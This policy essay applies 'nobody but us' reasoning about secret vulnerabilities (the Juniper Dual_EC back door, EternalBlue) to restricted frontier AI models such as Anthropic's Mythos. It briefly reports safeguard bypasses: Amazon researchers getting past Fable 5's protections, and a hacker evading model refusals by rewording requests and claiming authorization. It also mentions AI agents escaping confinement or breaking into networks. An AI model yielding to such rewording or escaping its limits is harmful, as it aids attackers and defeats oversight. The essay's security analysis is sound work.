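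Juniper Networks added the generator to its NetScreen firewalls in 2008, with its own *Q* in place of the one in the standard. These firewalls also run virtual private networks, and Juniper's customers included AT&T, Verizon, NATO and the US government. Juniper later said the design was safe because a second generator scrambled the output. Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues, in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered the software and found that a programming error kept the second generator from ever running. In the 2008 release, the random value that each device sends openly when it sets up a connection also grew from 20 bytes to 32, which exposed enough of the output for the attack to work. To confirm this, the team installed its own *Q* on a Juniper device and decrypted connections using only recorded traffic.

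In 2012, intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced *Q*. From then on, only those who knew the *d* for the new *Q*, presumably the intruders, could read the traffic. They hadn't needed to steal the original key. In a passage Buchanan quotes, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that they "merely had to re-key the existing back door's lock". Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015.

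The common account, that the NSA planted a back door and a rival took it over, may be right, but the evidence is much better for some parts of it than for others. Some of the best details come from Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), which relies on unnamed sources and an internal document.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone replaced *Q* in 2012 | Established by Checkoway and colleagues' analysis of the software; Juniper also announced that it had found unauthorized code |
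| The NSA designed the generator with a back door | Strongly implied by NSA documents that Edward Snowden leaked |
| The Pentagon pressed Juniper to use the generator | A former intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg so |
| The NSA knew the *d* for Juniper's original *Q* | No direct evidence; Juniper has not explained how it generated *Q* |
| The Chinese-linked group APT 5 replaced *Q* | Two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, according to Bloomberg |

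If the NSA had the original key, the swap would have locked it out of every device that installed the new software, and it might then have guessed that something was wrong. The NSA told Senator Ron Wyden's staff in 2018 that it had written a "lessons learned" report on the incident, but later said it couldn't find the report.

Juniper's code already contained Dual_EC_DRBG, so the intruders had to change only a few constants to create an eavesdropping back door, and the output still looked random to every test. Checkoway and colleagues argue that building one from scratch would have taken a series of invasive changes, each of which someone might have noticed. Their argument counters a possible defense of back doors, which is that anyone able to edit Juniper's source code could have added one anyway. The intruders did later add a secret password that opened the firewalls. According to Bloomberg,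 Juniper discovered in 2012 that hackers had stolen its source code, but thought they were after trade secrets. Juniper took three more years to find the change.

The Juniper case therefore counts against premises 2 and 3 even if the NSA never had a key. A secret key keeps others out only while nobody can change the software to accept a different key, and the NSA didn't control Juniper's software.

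### Was EternalBlue worth keeping?

Two days after WannaCry began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for "stockpiling" flaws and compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. In both cases, a government loses control of a weapon and other people get hurt. But the military would notice a missing missile, while someone who copies an exploit leaves the original in place and can use the copy on any number of targets. However, a patch protects every computer that installs it from all copies of the exploit, and there is no equivalent for stolen missiles. Smith also had an interest in blaming governments, since Microsoft had written the faulty code.

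Schneier makes a more careful case against the NSA in a 2017 essay. The agency knew how dangerous EternalBlue was and that critical American systems ran the vulnerable software, yet it left the flaw open for years. Schneier also blames the attackers, the Shadow Brokers, users who didn't patch and Microsoft, but he thinks any review process that allowed this wasn't serving national security well. He would let the government keep a flaw secret for six months, with another six in exceptional circumstances.

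Security researcher Robert Graham replied in June 2017 in Errata Security's *The NSA 0day debate*. He argues that the NSA pays for research or buys an exploit because it needs one for a particular purpose, rather than stumbling on flaws and then deciding what to do with them. If it had not looked for EternalBlue, he says, probably nobody would have found the flaw before Windows 10 made it obsolete. In his view, the realistic alternative to keeping the exploit was therefore never acquiring it, and Microsoft still would not have learned of the flaw.

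Graham's argument is a fair answer to the idea that the NSA withheld something Microsoft would otherwise have had. It is weaker as a defense of keeping the exploit for five years, because the NSA could have used it for a while and then told Microsoft. Whether anyone else would have found the flaw also matters less than Graham suggests, since EternalBlue got out through theft.

Graham's better argument is that disclosure can cause attacks too. Attackers find flaws by comparing a program before and after a patch. Conficker, a self-spreading program from 2008, exploited a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. The earlier Blaster took about as long to appear as WannaCry did, although its creators had almost no public details to work from. An earlier, quieter disclosure of the EternalBlue flaw might therefore have led to something like WannaCry anyway. Graham would hold the NSA responsible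 only for harm done before the patch.

That is a good reason not to attribute all the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya to secrecy. But two examples don't show how likely an attack would have been after an ordinary disclosure, and the Shadow Brokers gave attackers a working exploit.

Premise 4 also requires a value for the intelligence, which outsiders don't know. Buchanan points out that the EternalBlue decision is hard to evaluate without knowing what the NSA collected. If officials had put the chance of a leak at 10 percent and the damage at $10 billion, to use illustrative numbers, the expected harm would have been $1 billion. Intelligence that helped prevent a large terrorist attack could easily be worth more. "Unreal" suggests that the value was high, but the word comes from people who worked with the tool and doesn't describe what the intelligence achieved. The comparison also depends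 on whether officials count harm to foreigners, such as the patients of British hospitals, as fully as harm to Americans.

Even without that number, the case for secrecy probably weakened over time. In 2013 Snowden leaked many NSA files, and if Reuters' sources are right, the agency learned around then that its firewall tools were exposed too. Either event should have led it to think EternalBlue was more likely to leak. In the NSA's favor, the Post report that emptywheel quotes says the US military and many other institutions updated especially vulnerable software at some point after the NSA began using EternalBlue. That reduced the danger, but WannaCry still infected more than 300,000 computers. Schneier's time limit would have forced the NSA to tell Microsoft before any of this. Graham rejects the limit, but says that if the NSA can't keep its weapons secret, maybe it shouldn't have them.

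## Does the reasoning carry over to frontier AI?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. Its owner, or the owner's government, may treat a dangerous ability as safe to build, hold or use because rivals lack it. Writers on AI rarely call this NOBUS. Even Schneier, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay from May 2026, doesn't use the word. Anthropic gives other reasons for restricting its models, so the comparison is an analogy and not an account of the company's policy. Each premise has a counterpart:

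| Premise | Secret software flaw | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody else has it | No rival finds the flaw | No rival trains an equally capable model |
| 2. Holding and using it won't hand it over | Nobody steals or copies the exploit | Nobody steals the model, learns the training methods or imitates its answers |
| 3. The holder notices a loss in time | Users can patch the flaw before attacks begin | Defenders can fix what the model could attack |
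| 4. The gain outweighs the expected harm | Intelligence against the risk to users | The benefits of a lead against the risk if it ends |

### Mythos and the limits on access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had written many exploits without human help. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic let eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organizations use the model to find and fix flaws.

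Glasswing differs from NOBUS because Anthropic withheld a tool so that vendors could fix flaws, while the NSA keeps the flaws themselves secret. A Glasswing partner's patch could close a flaw that the NSA was secretly using.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA had the model too. In June, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a press report that the NSA was using it for attacks and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. A New York Times article, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), described the use as "experimental". Officials said the NSA was testing the US military's defenses and looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

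This second use raises the original NOBUS question again. If the NSA uses Mythos to find a flaw, it still has to decide whether to tell the vendor, but it now knows that any other Mythos user might find the same flaw.

The government also tried to control who else could use the model. That spring the White House rejected a plan to give about 70 more companies access, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. In June, after working with the government, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. On June 9 it released Mythos 5 to a few partners. It also released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public that day.

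Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

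Access is now wider but still conditional. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the latest version as open to security teams and life scientists who apply and are vetted. On November 30, Anthropic extended access to government security teams through Amazon's cloud service for US agencies (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026). The public can use the safeguarded version, Fable 5.2.

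### How long a lead lasts

In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Scores on CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry a simulated attack through to the end, fit that estimate. Mythos Preview completed 29 percent of its runs. By late November Anthropic was listing OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61 percent. Each company runs its own set of tasks, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is large enough to suggest that OpenAI passed Mythos Preview's level within eight months.

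Mythos 5.2 had reached 76 percent by then. So a given level of ability may stay exclusive for only a few months, even though the company that first reached it remains ahead. Zero-days are different, because a rival either knows about a flaw or doesn't.

Schneier doubts that Anthropic had much of a lead even in April. He points out that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. He also suspects a commercial motive, since Mythos was expensive to run and hinting at secret abilities could raise Anthropic's valuation.

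The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a more mixed conclusion. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some comparisons that found the two models equal used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

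Epoch AI's evidence on finding flaws is closer to Schneier's view. Glasswing's partners found a great many flaws, but they had up to $100 million in credits to spend on the search, and earlier models might have done well with that budget. Schneier writes that the security company AISLE reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Epoch AI describes AISLE's claim more narrowly, as showing that some small open models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had presented.

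Testing whether a model recognizes known flaws doesn't show how many false alarms it would raise on other code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and ten contain a flaw. A model that flags nine of the ten and 5 percent of the sound functions raises about 500 false alarms. If it flags only 0.1 percent of the sound functions, it raises about ten. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it.

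Even this advantage was hard to see in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, a number the maintainers still considered low. Fewer false alarms save labor, but they don't make a capability exclusive. A foreign intelligence agency could pay analysts to sort through 500 reports, though a small criminal group might struggle to.

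The June export controls show how easily officials can overestimate a lead. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find several flaws and write code that exploited one. Anthropic then tested weaker models. Several could find the same flaws, and every one could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted the controls lifted. But if the tests were sound, the government had restricted access to a capability that rivals already had.

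One of the models that succeeded was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with the hardware can download and run it. In its first public measurement of the gap, AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

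Epoch AI's result implies that the ordinary trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. If open-weight models follow four to seven months behind that trend, they will match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, about a year after its release. This estimate is rough, and it will be too long if the gap keeps shrinking. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip guessed one to two years.

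### What a rival could steal or copy

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, but ordinary customers never receive the weights. They send requests to the company's computers and get back only answers. Serving a model remotely is therefore safer than sending an exploit to a target, but it doesn't protect the exploits the model writes. If the NSA attacks a network with code that Mythos wrote, the target may still capture that code.

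An intruder or an employee could also take the weights themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that AI companies' security was too weak to keep their weights and training methods from China. He expected important methods to leak within 12 to 24 months. Methods may be harder to guard than weights, since an employee can remember one and take it to another job. The June order stopped some of the engineers who developed the models from using them, but those engineers still knew how they had built them.

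Chinese models have since come close to American ones. That doesn't prove Aschenbrenner right, because Chinese researchers could have worked out similar methods independently. Outsiders have trouble telling copying from independent work, just as APT31's copy of an NSA exploit was thought to be the group's own for four years.

A rival can also copy part of a stronger model's ability through distillation, which means sending it many requests and training another model to produce similar answers. Serving the model remotely doesn't prevent this, because customers still receive its answers. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes suspected distillation requests to a weaker model. That limits what a rival can collect, but only if the system detects the requests. To avoid detection, a rival could spread them over many accounts and make them look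 like normal work.

Vetting customers leaves fewer accounts to misuse, but Glasswing grew to about 200 organizations with the June expansion. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of letting an intruder use its access (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one intrusion in a year would be about 87 percent. A breach of Mythos's controlled access had already happened before that expansion, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, though its details remain unclear.

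Fable's safeguards are another weak point, because they are all that keeps the public from using Mythos's abilities. Anthropic says that no tester had found a general way around them by the end of June, but that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a hacker with little skill who used two older, less protected models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got past those by rewording the requests and stressing that the work was authorized. Uren points out that a criminal and a legitimate tester can make the same request and differ only in intent.

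### Noticing a loss and undoing it

If an intruder misuses a customer's account, the AI company may see the misuse in its records and can close the account. Anthropic keeps Mythos requests for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It can also withdraw a model from everyone, as it did in June. The NSA had no such control over EternalBlue once the Shadow Brokers had it.

Nobody can recall stolen model weights. The thief can run them on its own computers, where the company that trained them sees none of the requests, and can pass on copies. If a rival trains its own equally capable model, the company's security staff have no theft to detect. They may learn of the rival's progress only when it publishes or uses the model.

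Defenders could block EternalBlue with one patch, but no patch can disable a model in someone else's hands, so they have to fix the many flaws it could find. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching them. Schneier notes that many systems can't be patched at all. In October, Anthropic (2026) said that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

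### Who counts as "us"

When Hayden described the NOBUS test, "us" meant the US government. The company that holds Mythos has foreign staff and customers and was in open conflict with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk while the NSA kept using its model. The NSA, which attacks foreign networks, had Mythos, but a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for defending American networks, did not.

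Among US allies, British intelligence had access to Mythos through AISI, but foxphilip knew of no company or government in the European Union that had access at launch. Europeans use much of the same software as Americans, so they would also be harmed if a hostile state developed a similar capability. They benefit from patches to that software, but without access they couldn't use Mythos to check programs that only they maintain.

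Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem by sharing the model's results more widely than the model itself. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it would build Mythos into security tools that give users a patch or an alert without letting them direct the model. The NSA can't do the same with a zero-day, because giving users the patch reveals the flaw.

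The analogy also fails because an AI model can cause harm even if no rival has it. A zero-day does nothing until somebody exploits it, so its owner mainly has to worry about who else has it. But AI agents have escaped their confines or broken into outside networks on their own, according to the New York Times article. Keeping a model exclusive doesn't prevent such accidents, and a company that feels safe because no rival has its model may overlook them.

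### What a temporary lead can buy

Defenders of restricted access can accept that every lead ends and still argue that a few months are valuable. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in Firefox and fixed them, so they are no longer available to anyone who later gets a similar model. Anthropic also limits its own secrecy. It withholds a flaw's details until a patch is available, but for many flaws it has published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from those details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but it will later let anyone confirm that Anthropic had them at the time. Critics of the NSA have asked for a similar commitment to eventual disclosure.

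Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on improving security instead. The two policies are compatible, though, because delaying bad actors' access gives defenders more time to improve security. Uren's objection is strongest against governments that restrict access and then leave security flaws unfixed.

Chips may make a lead last longer. US experts estimate that China is perhaps six months or less behind the United States in models, but it is probably years behind in making advanced chips. The need for chips is the same kind of barrier as the need for supercomputers in Hayden's example. It holds even if someone steals the weights, because a thief with few chips can run few copies. But the barrier is getting lower. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. Mythos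 5.2, a more capable model, costs $8 and $40, which is 68 percent less. A price cut that large suggests that the running cost has fallen too, though the two aren't the same. Scarce chips limit how many targets an attacker can pursue at once, but breaking into one hospital or power company may not take many chips.

The most ambitious argument is that an AI lead could grow. A model that writes good code can help its owner build the next model, which may write even better code. A zero-day has no comparable effect. If AI leads do grow this way, a developer with a small advantage today could end up with capabilities that nobody else has for years.

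AISI's figures don't show this happening, since the gap between open-weight models and the closed frontier has narrowed. But AISI compared released models, and a company's lead could be growing in models it hasn't released. Compounding would also make losing the secret more damaging. Rivals would have more reason to steal the weights early, and a thief would get both the current model and its help in building the next one.
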